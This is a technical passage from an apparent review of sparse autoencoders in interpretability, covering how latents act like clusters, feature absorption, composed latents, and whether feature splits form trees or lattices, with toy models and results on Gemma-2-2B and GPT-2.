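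A latent in a large dictionary can fire on fewer than one activation in 2,000, even though the half-space where it fires extends to infinity. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) partly explains this selectivity. In every layer and model it examined, activations point in similar directions, close to a dominant mean direction. An encoder row with a large component along that mean would respond to nearly all of them, so the rows tend to be almost orthogonal to it. A latent's value therefore depends on how an activation differs from the average, and its boundary can separate a small fraction of the activations from the rest.

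### Which concepts each encoder can isolate

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that the shape of a latent's firing set determines which concepts it can detect, where detecting a concept means firing on every example of it and on nothing else. If an encoder's firing sets can only be half-spaces, none of its latents can detect a concept that a flat boundary can't separate from the other data. The table summarises their analysis. JumpReLU is a variant of ReLU that sets every value below a learned threshold to zero, and SpaDE is their own design.

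| Encoder | Firing set of one latent | Concepts it can isolate | Latents that fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | Half-space | Separable by a flat boundary | Varies |
| TopK | Union of pyramids with a common tip | Separable by angle | Fixed at k |
| SpaDE | Union of regions near a prototype | Separable by distance | Varies |

The entry for TopK applies when the latents have no offsets of their own. A top-1 encoder with suitable offsets can also separate groups by distance, as the nearest-centroid encoder does.

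Hindupur and colleagues tested the argument on six round clusters in the plane, spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin at distances that alternate between 1 and 3. Each near cluster lies inside the triangle formed by the three far ones, so any half-plane that contains it must also contain at least one far cluster. They measured how well each latent matched a cluster with the F1 score, which combines the share of the points on which the latent fires that belong to the cluster with the share of the cluster's points on which the latent fires. A perfect match scores 1.

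The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 on a far cluster but no more than 0.5 on a near one. This is because a half-plane that directly faces a near cluster also contains the far clusters on either side, so only a third of its points belong to the near cluster, which gives an F1 score of 0.5.

TopK had middling scores on both clusters, although all six clusters are separable by angle. Hindupur and colleagues suggest this may be because its latents varied in quality. The choice of k may also have mattered. They used values from 4 to 64 and so did not test k = 1, where the link to clustering is closest.

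A second experiment used five clusters that spread out in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other encoders could use more latents for the more complex clusters, and most of these encoders explained more than 80% of the variance in nearly all five clusters.

### An encoder based on distance

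SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder) compares an activation with a list of learned points called prototypes. It multiplies the squared distance to each prototype by −λ, where λ is a learned positive number, so nearer prototypes get higher scores. The sparsemax function then subtracts the same amount from every score and replaces negative results with zero. The amount is whatever makes the remaining values add up to 1.

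Suppose two prototypes lie on a line at 0 and 4, and the input is 1. The squared distances are 1 and 9. With λ = 1/16, the latents' values are 0.75 and 0.25. If the decoder uses the prototypes as its directions, the reconstruction is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 1, which matches the input exactly. With λ = 1, the values are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is 0, the nearest prototype, as in k-means.

SpaDE is therefore closer to k-means than the other encoders. When only one latent fires, its value must be 1. SpaDE's sparsity penalty multiplies each latent's value by the squared distance from the activation to that latent's prototype, so with one active latent the penalty is the quantity that k-means minimises. When several latents fire, the activation belongs partly to several nearby prototypes.

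In the test with six clusters, SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both the near and the far cluster. Hindupur and colleagues also trained SpaDE on DINOv2, an image model, and on a small language model that had learned an artificial grammar, where different parts of speech form clusters. On both models, SpaDE's best latents matched the categories more closely than the other encoders' best latents did. On DINOv2, they matched a few of the ten image classes perfectly, including French horns and petrol pumps.

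These tests favour clustering because they used only mutually exclusive concepts. A word in the artificial grammar has one part of speech, and each image has one class label. The results show that a distance-based encoder is better at finding groups when the data contain them, but they provide little evidence about features that occur together in many combinations. SpaDE can also divide a group too finely. In the plane, it appeared to split one of the six clusters in two, which resembles feature splitting, although that cluster had no internal structure.

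### Small dictionaries used for clustering

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) deliberately used sparse autoencoders as a clustering method, to identify the kinds of step that language models take when they write out their reasoning, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They collected about 430,000 sentences of reasoning from each model, averaged the activations within each sentence, and trained TopK autoencoders on these averages with k = 3 and only 5 to 50 latents. The dictionary size sets the number of categories, and k = 3 reflects their assumption that a sentence belongs to one to three of them.

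Another language model then named each category from example sentences. Venhoff and colleagues scored the resulting lists on three criteria: whether a language model could sort sentences by the descriptions, how well sentences fitted their categories, and whether the categories differed in meaning. Across nine models, the scores improved with more categories but began to level off between 10 and 20. Human labels agreed with 14 of one model's 15 categories.

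The small dictionaries also seemed stable. Venhoff and colleagues trained one 15-latent dictionary five times from different random starting points and matched the latents between runs. On average, 93.3% of the pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.7, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large dictionaries. However, they also found that decoder directions within a dictionary usually had cosine similarities close to 1. If that was true of this dictionary, the similarity between latents for two different categories could also have exceeded 0.7.

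After finding the categories, Venhoff and colleagues used the latents as regions rather than directions. They labelled each position in the text with the latent that had the highest value there, which turns the overlapping categories into a partition. To make a model perform a given kind of reasoning step, they trained a new vector for each category instead of adding the latent's decoder direction to the model's activations. They did this because an autoencoder's directions account for variation in the activations and may not cause the behaviour.

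Venhoff and colleagues used the categories to decide when to add the new vectors to models that had not yet been trained to reason. This closed about 76% of the performance gap to the reasoning versions trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% of the gap to those trained to imitate another model's reasoning. The lists of categories were of similar quality in both cases, so Venhoff and colleagues attribute the difference to the vectors.

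## Why does the sparsity penalty favour one latent per group?

During training, the sparsity penalty encourages sparse autoencoders to sort activations into groups. Their design doesn't require this, since most can use dozens of latents on one activation. But when a general feature always accompanies more specific ones, using one latent for each combination incurs a smaller penalty than using separate latents for the general feature and the specific one.

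### A parent feature and its children

Suppose a network has a feature for words that start with S, with direction p, and n features for particular words that start with S, with directions c₁ to c_n. Here p is the parent and the others are its children. All the directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. Each activation contains the parent and exactly one child:

x = p + cᵢ.

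Two dictionaries reconstruct all of these activations perfectly. The additive dictionary has n + 1 latents, one for the parent and one for each child. The parent latent and one child latent fire on each activation, each with a value of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. The other dictionary has n latents, with decoder directions (p + cᵢ)/√2, scaled to unit length. One latent fires on each activation, with a value of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41.

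A composed latent is one whose decoder direction is a sum of features, such as (p + cᵢ)/√2. It lowers the L1 penalty, which adds up the latents' activations. If p and cᵢ are orthogonal unit vectors, reconstructing p + cᵢ takes a single activation of √2 with the composed latent, but two activations of 1 with separate latents. A TopK autoencoder has no such penalty, but composed latents help it too, because they free one of its k active latents to represent something else.

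This comparison leaves out the decoder's offset. If every activation in a dataset contained p, the offset could supply it without adding to the sparsity penalty. In a real dataset most activations lack p, so the offset can't do this.

A dictionary with fewer than n latents has to make some children share. Suppose one latent covers g equally common children, and no other latent fires on them. The best it can do is to reproduce the centroid of the group, p + (c₁ + … + c_g)/g. This gets the parent exactly right but spreads the child's part evenly over all g children, so the squared error is

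(1 − 1/g)² + (g − 1)/g² = 1 − 1/g.

K-means would give the same reconstruction and the same error for this group. With four children, the results are:

| Latents | Children that share a latent | Squared error | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄} | 0.75 | 0% |
| 2 | {c₁, c₂}, {c₃, c₄} | 0.5 | 33% |
| 4 | {c₁}, {c₂}, {c₃}, {c₄} | 0 | 100% |

As in feature splitting, coarse groups divide when the dictionary grows. The shortage of latents is enough to explain the coarse groups, because two latents with no offset cannot reduce the average error below 0.5, even if both can fire at once. The sparsity penalty matters once the dictionary has room for every child, because it then favours composed latents over a separate latent for the parent.

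The average error in this model depends only on the number of groups, so the model does not favour any particular tree. Splitting the children into {c₁, c₂, c₃} and {c₄} gives the same error as splitting them into two pairs. A dictionary of three latents could put c₁ and c₃ together even if the dictionary of two had separated them. In a real network some children are probably more alike than others, and grouping similar children leaves less error.

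The result also depends on only one child being present at a time. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out what happens when several children of one parent occur together, as when a text mentions apples, pears and bananas. Suppose a children are present, each adding p plus a part of its own with length s, and each active latent costs λ. One latent per child costs aλ and leaves no error. A single latent for the parent costs λ and leaves an error of as². The parent latent is therefore cheaper when

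λ > s² · a/(a − 1).

When only one child is present, the penalty never favours a single latent for the whole family, however large it is. With two children present, it does so only if λ exceeds 2s², and with five, only if λ exceeds 1.25s². A strong penalty can therefore favour either one latent per child or one latent for the whole family, depending on how often the children occur together. TopK autoencoders trained on artificial data of this kind switched from one solution to the other at about the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which all had families of 16 children, the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's own parts.

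### When the parent occurs alone

Many words that start with S are too rare to have a feature of their own. Suppose that p therefore occurs without a child on a fraction q of the activations. Both dictionaries now need n + 1 latents, because the one with composed latents needs a latent for p as well. The average L1 penalties are

additive: q + 2(1 − q)

composed: q + √2(1 − q).

If the parent occurs alone half of the time, the average sparsity penalty is 1.5 with separate parent and child latents and about 1.21 with composed latents. The composed latents have a lower average penalty as long as children sometimes occur.

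Child latents with decoder directions p + cᵢ work only if the parent latent stays off when a child is present, since otherwise the reconstruction would contain too much of p. This happens if the parent latent's encoder row is p − c₁ − … − c_n, which gives a value of 1 on p alone and 0 on p + cᵢ. If p is "starts with S", the parent latent's decoder direction still represents "starts with S", but the latent fires only on S-words that have no latent of their own. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this feature absorption, because the more specific latent has absorbed the general feature's direction.

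Absorption makes the firing sets behave like clusters. In the additive dictionary, the firing set for the word "short" lies inside the firing set for "starts with S", so both latents fire on "short". After absorption the two sets no longer overlap, and the latents partition the family, with every activation in exactly one firing set.

The latents act as alternatives only within a family. If an activation contains features from two unrelated families, one latent from each can fire, and their contributions add up. A dictionary with a lot of absorption would therefore resemble several clusterings of the same data, one for each family, whose centroids add together. The composed latents also share the parent direction p, so any two of them in the toy model have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

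Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption can develop gradually. They considered a parent p and a single child c, with a number δ between 0 and 1 that sets how far absorption has gone. The parent latent has encoder row p − δc and decoder direction p, and the child latent has encoder row c and decoder direction c + δp. On an activation p + c the two values are 1 − δ and 1, so the reconstruction is

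(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c.

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, while the sum of the values falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises. The sum falls this far partly because the child's decoder direction can grow longer than one. If its length stays fixed at one, the sum is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to √2. Every step towards absorption still lowers the loss, so there is no barrier to absorption during training.

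Trained autoencoders behave as the proof predicts. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four latents on artificial activations made from four orthogonal features. One feature occurred 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When all four were independent, each got its own latent. When one of the rarer features occurred only together with the common one, the rarer feature's latent absorbed the common feature's direction, and the common feature's latent stopped firing when both were present. The other two features, which were still independent, each kept a latent that represented only that feature.

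The separation was less clean when the parent and child could vary independently. A composed latent fixes the ratio of p to c, so it cannot follow changes in the strength of one alone. When the researchers let the parent's strength vary a little, the parent latent compensated by firing weakly, with a value of 0.22 when both features were at full strength, and switched off when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. In another test, where the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent had a value of 0.67 when the child was present and 1 when the parent was alone. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. The firing sets overlap again, although the latents still divide the parent's direction between them.

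Absorption also appeared in a variant of TopK that allows an average of k latents per activation. Chanin and colleagues tested it with 12 features and k = 2. The probabilities they chose imply an average of 2.14 features per activation, slightly more than the autoencoder could represent separately. Absorbing the parent into the child lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.9. The experiment therefore shows that absorption occurs when k is slightly too small, but it didn't test whether absorption also occurs when k is large enough.

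### Measuring absorption in a language model

To find absorption in a real model, researchers need to know in advance which inputs a feature should fire on. Chanin and colleagues therefore used the first letters of words. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders trained on it. Their autoencoders had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Each prompt listed some words with their first letters and ended with a word whose first letter the model had to give.

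For each letter, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from an activation's component along one direction. They then looked for the latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe. Usually one or two latents stood out, but in every autoencoder they identified first letters less well than the probes did. When L0 was low, these latents seldom fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. They missed fewer when L0 was high, but fired on more wrong words.

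One latent at layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S well, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent does on other S-words. It therefore contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

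Switching off this latent lowered the model's score for the letter S far more than switching off any other. Removing the part of the latent's decoder direction that lay along the probe made this large effect disappear. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" part of the "short" latent to spell the word, as expected from the toy model.

To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues used the following procedure for each letter:

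1. Find the latents that represent the letter, starting with the best one and adding another only if it raises the F1 score of a combined classifier by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much switching off each active latent would lower the score of the correct letter, compared with the average score of the other letters.
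4. Count the word as absorbed if one latent's effect is larger than the next by at least 1.0 and that latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. The first step keeps ordinary splitting out of the count. For example, one dictionary had one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a small l. Together they still covered the letter, so anyone looking for L-words could use both. Absorption is harder to notice because the exceptions look arbitrary. A latent that seemed to detect deception could fail to activate on the kinds of deception that had their own latents.

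Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, as the toy model predicts, because a larger dictionary has room for more child latents and a stronger sparsity penalty means absorption reduces the loss more. They also found it in autoencoders they trained on two other small models. Those for Qwen2 0.5B used an L1 penalty, and those for Llama 3.2 1B used either an L1 penalty or TopK.

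The measured rate is probably too low because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction, as well as partial absorption, where the main latent still fires weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it gives its answer, so switching off latents at the original word has little effect. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a graded measure that avoids some of these problems. It measures how much the other latents contribute when the main latents supply less of the probe's direction than the activation contains. The paper also applies this measure to families of concepts other than letters.

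The firing sets in Gemma-2-2B are much less tidy than those in the toy model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied 36 autoencoders on the first-letter task. In one TopK dictionary of about 4,000 latents, the latent for S missed 682 tokens that start with S, and 306 of these activated a latent for the letters "st". That latent also fired on the token "estanding", which doesn't start with S. Across the 36 autoencoders, about half of the tokens that activated the absorbing latents started with a different letter. Absorption therefore removes much of the overlap between general and specific latents, but the specific latents do not divide the general feature's tokens as neatly as clusters would.

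In the TopK autoencoders, the parent latent usually had a positive score on the tokens it missed, but at least k other latents scored higher. This suggests that the parent would fire on those tokens if k were larger. As L0 increased, the probability that the parent latent fired, given that a child latent fired, rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99. At the middle L0, the child's firing set lay mostly inside the parent's, as in the additive dictionary. At the highest L0, the parent latents were so broad that they mixed unrelated concepts.

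### Narrow features or sums of features?

The toy model assumes that p and cᵢ are the network's real features and that the penalty produces (p + cᵢ)/√2. In their conjecture about "true features", Bricken and colleagues instead treat the narrow latents in a large dictionary as closer to what the network represents.

Demian Till argued soon afterwards that the L1 penalty could lead autoencoders to learn common combinations of features instead of the features themselves. A latent for "the" in algebra texts would then be the sum of a feature for "the" and a feature for algebra. Both accounts explain why split latents have similar decoder directions. Bricken and colleagues attribute the similarity to similar effects on the model's output, while on Till's account the latents share an ingredient. The clusters on Bricken and colleagues' map of decoder directions therefore can't decide between them.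 The accounts differ on other points:

| | Narrow features | Composed latents |
|---|---|---|
| Broad latents in larger dictionaries | Give way to narrower ones | Can return if enough latents may fire |
| Weaker sparsity, same dictionary size | Narrow latents remain | General and specific latents separate |
| Decoder directions of narrow latents | Need not have common parts | Sums of a few shared directions |
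| Effects of narrow latents on the output | More specific than a sum of general effects | Sums of the ingredients' effects |

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested Till's argument on data with known features. They used two pairs of features, and each input contained one feature from each pair, such as a shape and a colour. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions along their own axis, so an input with two equally strong features lay on a diagonal. The autoencoders mostly learned the diagonals, which represent combinations of features, across a range of learning rates and penalty weights.

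The result is weaker than it first appears. In the first dataset, the two features in an input always had the same strength, so every input lay exactly on one of four diagonals. A reader commented that this made the diagonals the true features of the data, and Anders agreed. In a second dataset the strengths varied independently, but the reader raised a similar objection that the data filled a square, whose natural directions are still the diagonals.

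A third version partly addresses this objection by making 75% of the inputs contain only one feature, so the autoencoder saw each feature alone much more often than in a pair. Autoencoders found the single features more often than before, but many still learned composed pairs. Penalising similar decoder directions did not help, because the four diagonals are as far apart as the four axes.

Anders and colleagues also point out that their case is unusual, because two pairs of features have only four combinations. Two sets of ten features would have 100 combinations but only 20 features, and each combination would be much rarer than the features in it. They expect autoencoders to learn the single features there. Composed latents should therefore be most common where a few combinations occur very often, or where a specific feature never occurs without a general one.

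Peng and colleagues provide evidence from real models and explain splitting by considering a parent with two children, represented by one, two or three latents. With one latent, the best direction is mostly the parent with a little of each child, and the latent fires on the whole family. With two, the best directions are the sums of the parent and each child, so no latent fires on the whole family. With three, the dictionary can represent the parent and both children separately if enough latents are allowed to fire. A broad latent should therefore disappear in medium-sized dictionaries and come back in large ones, as the latent for words beginning with "a" did.

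The decoder directions fit this account. Peng and colleagues expressed latents from smaller dictionaries as weighted sums of latents from their largest one. The 512-latent dictionary's general latent for "a" was 0.91 times the general "a" direction plus small amounts of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In the 2,048-latent dictionary, the latent for "ab" was 0.85 times the "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the "a" direction, and the latents for "ap" and "as" were similar mixtures. The parent's coefficient in these latents is less than half the child's, whereas the two are equal in the toy model.

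This analysis treats the latents of the largest dictionary as the basic features, so it cannot show that they are basic. A comparison between two dictionary sizes is more informative. Among latents for one- and two-letter beginnings with "a", the median cosine similarity between decoder directions fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of about 32,000 latents to 0.008 in one of about 131,000. If the narrower latents were only packing more tightly into the same region, their similarity should not have fallen almost to zero. However, the larger dictionary also allowed twice as many latents to fire, so the comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of sparsity.

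Peng and colleagues infer that the San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet are also composed, and that the penalty used to train those dictionaries was too strong. But they tested only embedding models, and features in the middle layers of a language model may behave differently.

The latents' effects on the output are mixed evidence on whether they combine broader features or represent narrow ones. Removing one component from the direction of the "short" latent removed its effect on spelling, which is good evidence that this latent is a combination. Bricken and colleagues' latents for "the" in different subjects boost suitable next words, such as "quotient" in algebra, but this supports narrow features only if the boost is larger than separate features for "the" and algebra would produce together.

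In some cases, the activations alone are not enough to distinguish a parent feature with a child from two features that never occur together. If the child never occurs without its parent and their relative strength is always the same, then a parent with direction p and a child with direction c describe exactly the same data as two separate features with directions p and p + c. The two descriptions can be distinguished only if the strengths vary independently or if later layers of the network use p separately. For "the" in different subjects, one test would be to remove the direction that all the latents share and see whether the model still predicts "quotient" in algebra and "spacetime" in physics.

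## Do the splits form a tree?

Bricken and colleagues saw latents merge as well as split in their one-layer model, which a tree doesn't allow. Later, the San Francisco latent in Claude 3 Sonnet split into two latents and then eleven across three dictionaries, which looked like levels of a cluster tree. Checking how well a tree describes real dictionaries requires a definition that researchers can apply to firing sets.

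### A test for nesting

In the previous section, parents and children were features. Here a parent is a latent in a small dictionary, and its children are the latents that replace it in a larger one. They form part of a cluster tree if they meet three conditions:

1. No two children fire on the same activation.
2. The children together fire on the same activations as the parent.
3. Each child's firing set lies inside the firing set of only one latent in the smaller dictionary.

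In their geometric account of autoencoders, Zhang and colleagues define feature splitting by the first two conditions. If θ is the parent's firing set and θ₁ to θ_r are those of its children, then

θ ≈ θ₁ ∪ θ₂ ∪ … ∪ θ_r, with θᵢ ∩ θⱼ ≈ ∅ for any two different children.

They expect the children's firing sets to overlap little, because an activation in several of them would use up several active latents. Their definition leaves out the third condition, and they note that separately trained dictionaries need not be nested.

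Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, describe a perfect split, in which the children share the parent's decoder direction and each has the parent's value on its own part of the firing set and zero elsewhere. The reconstruction doesn't change. A child that accounts for a share s of the parent's average squared value has an activation similarity of √s with the parent, so a child with a quarter of the total has a similarity of only 0.5. Matching latents by activation similarity can therefore miss children with small shares, even in a perfect split, unless the measure is masked as Bricken and colleagues' was.

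Similar decoder directions can't establish that one latent's firing set lies inside another's. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have the same decoder direction and never fire together. They also prove that two latents can fire in exact proportion even when their decoder directions are at right angles.

Zhang and colleagues measured the firing sets directly on the first-letter task in Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, they took the region that represents it in a dictionary of about 4,000 latents. In a dictionary of about 65,000 latents with the same or a similar L0, they counted a latent as a fragment if at least half of the tokens it fired on lay in that region.

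| Larger dictionary | L0 | Median number of fragments | Share of region covered | Fragments firing on each covered token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 40 | 579 | 75% | 1.9 |
| TopK | 160 | 1,922 | 74% | 2.3 |
| TopK | 640 | 39,400 | 97% | 510.9 |
| ReLU | 187 | 117 | 60% | 1.6 |

If the splits formed a tree, the fragments would cover 100% of the region and exactly one would fire on each token they cover (last two columns). In three of the four dictionaries, the fragments miss between a quarter and two fifths of the region, and about two of them fire on each token they cover. The fragments in the TopK dictionary with an L0 of 640 cover nearly everything, but about 60% of its latents count as fragments and more than 500 of them fire at once.

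The rule for counting fragments is lenient, since almost half of a fragment's firing set can lie outside the region. A stricter rule could only lower the coverage. But first letters are an unusual subject, and the tokens came from a vocabulary list instead of running text, so other families of latents may split more cleanly.

### Latents without a parent

Leask and colleagues compared whole dictionaries by moving latents from one to another, a method they call stitching. They used their eight GPT-2 Small dictionaries, each twice the size of the one before, and two public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

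Stitching works because a reconstruction is a sum, so researchers can add a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and leave everything else in place. If the smaller dictionary lacks what the latent represents, the error falls. If it already has a latent for the same thing, the reconstruction contains that part twice and the error usually rises. The full procedure has four steps:

1. For each latent in the larger dictionary, find the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the smaller one.
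2. Call the latent novel if this similarity is below a threshold, and a reconstruction latent otherwise.
3. Add the novel latents to the smaller dictionary.
4. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller dictionary that is similar enough, and swap each linked group as a whole.

The threshold was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma, because latents below these values tended to reduce the error when added. A short calculation gives nearly the same threshold as GPT-2's. Suppose an activation contains a new latent's direction d with strength f, and the closest latent in the smaller dictionary has a cosine similarity of s with d. At its best value, fs, the closest latent leaves a squared error of f²(1 − s²). Adding the new latent on top, with strength f, changes the squared error to f²s². This reduces the error only if s² is below one half, or s is below about 0.71. Gemma's lower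 threshold suggests that several latents in the smaller dictionary often supply parts of the same direction, which this calculation ignores.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 latents of the smallest. Of these 657, 628 reduced the error when added one at a time, compared with 281 of the other 879. Adding all 657 together reduced it by almost 10%.

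One of the novel latents fires on "make sure". Its closest matches in the smaller dictionary have cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. Both dictionaries reconstruct activations less accurately where this latent fires than where it doesn't, but the gap is twice as large for the smaller dictionary (0.59 compared with 0.29).

Chance differences between training runs can't explain so many novel latents. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, only 6% of latents had no match above 0.7. When they compared a dictionary of 768 latents with one of 1,536, 43% of the latents in the larger dictionary had no such match. The larger dictionary has 879 reconstruction latents, only 111 more than the total number of latents in the smaller one. Most of the added capacity therefore went to directions that the smaller dictionary lacked rather than to splitting existing latents.

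In a refinement, every new group has a parent, because the coarser partition already covers every point and all the points in a new group come from the same older group. A larger sparse autoencoder can have latents without parents, because the latents of a smaller one can fire on an activation without representing everything in it. Even in the smallest dictionary, dozens of latents fire on an average activation, so some of them presumably fire on "make sure" too. They represent other properties of the activation, and the part that the new latent supplies is left in the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error.

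The clustering view could still account for novel features. A clustering can have a large group of miscellaneous points with a centroid close to the overall mean. If a clustering with more groups put some of those points in a separate group, the new centroid could point in a direction unlike any of the old ones, and it would be novel by the cosine test. But each family of features would need its own miscellaneous group, because the activations in question already belong to dozens of other firing sets.

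The reconstruction latents behave more like the latents in a split. Leask and colleagues went from 768 latents to 1,536, and on through each size to 12,288, by adding the novel latents and then swapping the linked groups. Adding novel latents increased L0 and swapping groups reduced it, and on average both improved the reconstruction. When they swapped single groups between dictionaries, L0 almost always fell but the error generally rose. The groups from the larger dictionaries therefore seem to contain much the same information as those they replace, in a sparser form.

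### Latents with several parents

Some reconstruction latents were similar to more than one latent in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues give examples but no count, and a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 makes such latents hard to find. A latent's squared cosine similarities with orthogonal directions sum to at most 1, and two similarities of 0.7 already sum to 0.98 when squared. A latent can therefore have at most two orthogonal parents, and only if it is an almost equal mixture of both. Peng and colleagues found a narrow latent for "ab" that was mostly "ab" with a smaller part of "a", and it would not have counted as a child of "a".

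A latent might have two parents, such as one for a colour and one for a shape. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, and every input has one of each. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and two of them fire on every input. A larger dictionary can have nine composed latents, one for each combination of colour and shape. The sparsity penalty favours these because only one has to fire on each input.

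The blue latent splits into blue circle, blue square and blue triangle. These children never fire together, and they cover all the blue inputs, so they meet the first two conditions. But blue square is also a child of the square latent, so it fails the third. The nine combinations refine both the division by colour and the division by shape, and each division gives a tree on its own. The two trees can't be combined into one, because neither division refines the other.

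A lattice can hold both the colour groups and the shape groups. In a lattice of sets, any two sets have a smallest set that contains both and a largest set that lies inside both. Here the lattice has 17 sets: all the inputs, the three colours, the three shapes, the nine combinations, and the empty set. The smallest set that contains blue square and blue circle is blue, and the largest set inside both blue and square is blue square. A cluster tree would have to divide by either colour or shape first, so its top level would separate the blue squares from either the red squares or the blue circles.

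Real latents can also have two parents because a latent may fire on tokens outside the category it is matched to. For each category of tokens, such as the words that start with "t", Zhang and colleagues looked for the latent with the smallest firing set that fires on at least 70% of the tokens. The latent for a letter usually fires when that letter is near the start of a word, so it also fires on many words with the letter in second place. The latents for "t" and "w" therefore both fire on words that start with "tw". The latent for "w" has the smaller firing set, so "tw" is placed under "w", although every word that starts with "tw" starts with "t".

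They repeated this for 58,104 combinations of an autoencoder, a broad category and a narrow category inside it. The two latents were nested in the right order in only 0.8% of cases. In 39%, both categories had the same latent, and in 29%, neither latent's firing set contained the other. For letter prefixes, this last outcome occurred 27% of the time, compared with 1.4% for random subsets of the same size, so chance doesn't explain why small categories fall outside their parents. This test uses human-defined categories within one dictionary, so it doesn't measure splitting itself, but it does show that a tree in the data need not become a tree of latents.

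The latents sometimes form a sensible hierarchy of their own. Starting from the latents, Zhang and colleagues found ones for Reuters and CNN that fired only where a latent for news media also fired. The narrow latent was a special case of the broad one in 70% of the pairs they tested where the broad latent fired on less than 1% of tokens, but in only 3% of those where it fired on more than 10%. Since 87% of the narrow latents were contained in one of these very broad latents, most cases of containment had little to do with meaning.

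*Tree SAE* (2026) similarly warns that containment is necessary but not sufficient for a parent-child relation. It describes a narrow latent that fires only on text unrelated to its supposed parent's concept, where the parent has a low, spurious value. Whether links are found also depends on the encoder. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) links two latents if the parent fires on at least 90% of the child's examples, weighted by how strongly the child fires. This method usually finds no links in matching-pursuit autoencoders, whose design makes latents with similar directions less likely to fire together.

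Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, allowed each latent to have no parent, one parent or several. They linked latents within one dictionary of 30,720 latents, all at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. About 65% had neither parents nor children, and another 12% had only children. The distinction between a tree and a lattice therefore matters only for the remaining 23% or so. Of these, 76% had one parent, as in a tree, and 24% had several.

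One latent in this dictionary fires on "appellant" in court documents. Its three parents fire on appellate expressions, on forms of "appeal" and "appellant", and on words for the parties to a lawsuit. All three parents fired on 442 of the 484 tokens that activated the child, and they fired together on only six other tokens in a sample of 4.9 million. The tokens that activate the child are therefore nearly the same as those that activate all three parents.

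This dictionary was trained to make such relations clearer, so its proportions may not apply to ordinary dictionaries. When Shen and colleagues looked for the same kinds of relation in an ordinary dictionary after training, 72% of the relations with one parent still held on new activations, but only 33% of those with several parents did. A latent can appear to have an extra parent because it fires with another latent by coincidence, because two latents are near-copies, or because one of the apparent parents is a grandparent. Counts of latents with several parents in ordinary dictionaries therefore likely include many false cases.

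### Separately fitted clusterings don't nest either

Even if the splits don't form a tree, the latents could still be clusters, because the clusters from separate runs of k-means may not nest either, as with the points 1 to 6 earlier. Evenly spread data show how much less accurate the clusters would be if they had to nest.

Suppose the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A cluster of length L contributes L³/12 to the average squared error, so for a given number of clusters the error is lowest when they all have the same length. Two clusters therefore meet at 1/2, and three meet at 1/3 and 2/3. The middle cluster of the three contains points from both clusters in the two-cluster solution, so it has two parents.

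Nesting would make the three clusters less accurate. The best clustering explains 89% of the variance, while keeping the boundary at 1/2 and dividing one of the halves explains only 84%. When each run starts from scratch, nothing in k-means favors the less accurate nested clusters, and the same is true of sparse autoencoders.

When the number of clusters on a line grows by one, most of the new clusters overlap more than one older cluster. If ten clusters become eleven, only the two at the ends each lie inside a single older cluster. Doubling the number produces perfect nesting on a line, because each cluster divides in half, but this doesn't carry over to higher dimensions. In the plane, large numbers of k-means clusters on evenly spread data are close to regular hexagons, and a regular hexagon can't be cut into smaller regular hexagons. Leask and colleagues also double the size of their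 dictionaries, but this gives little reason to expect nesting in 768 dimensions.

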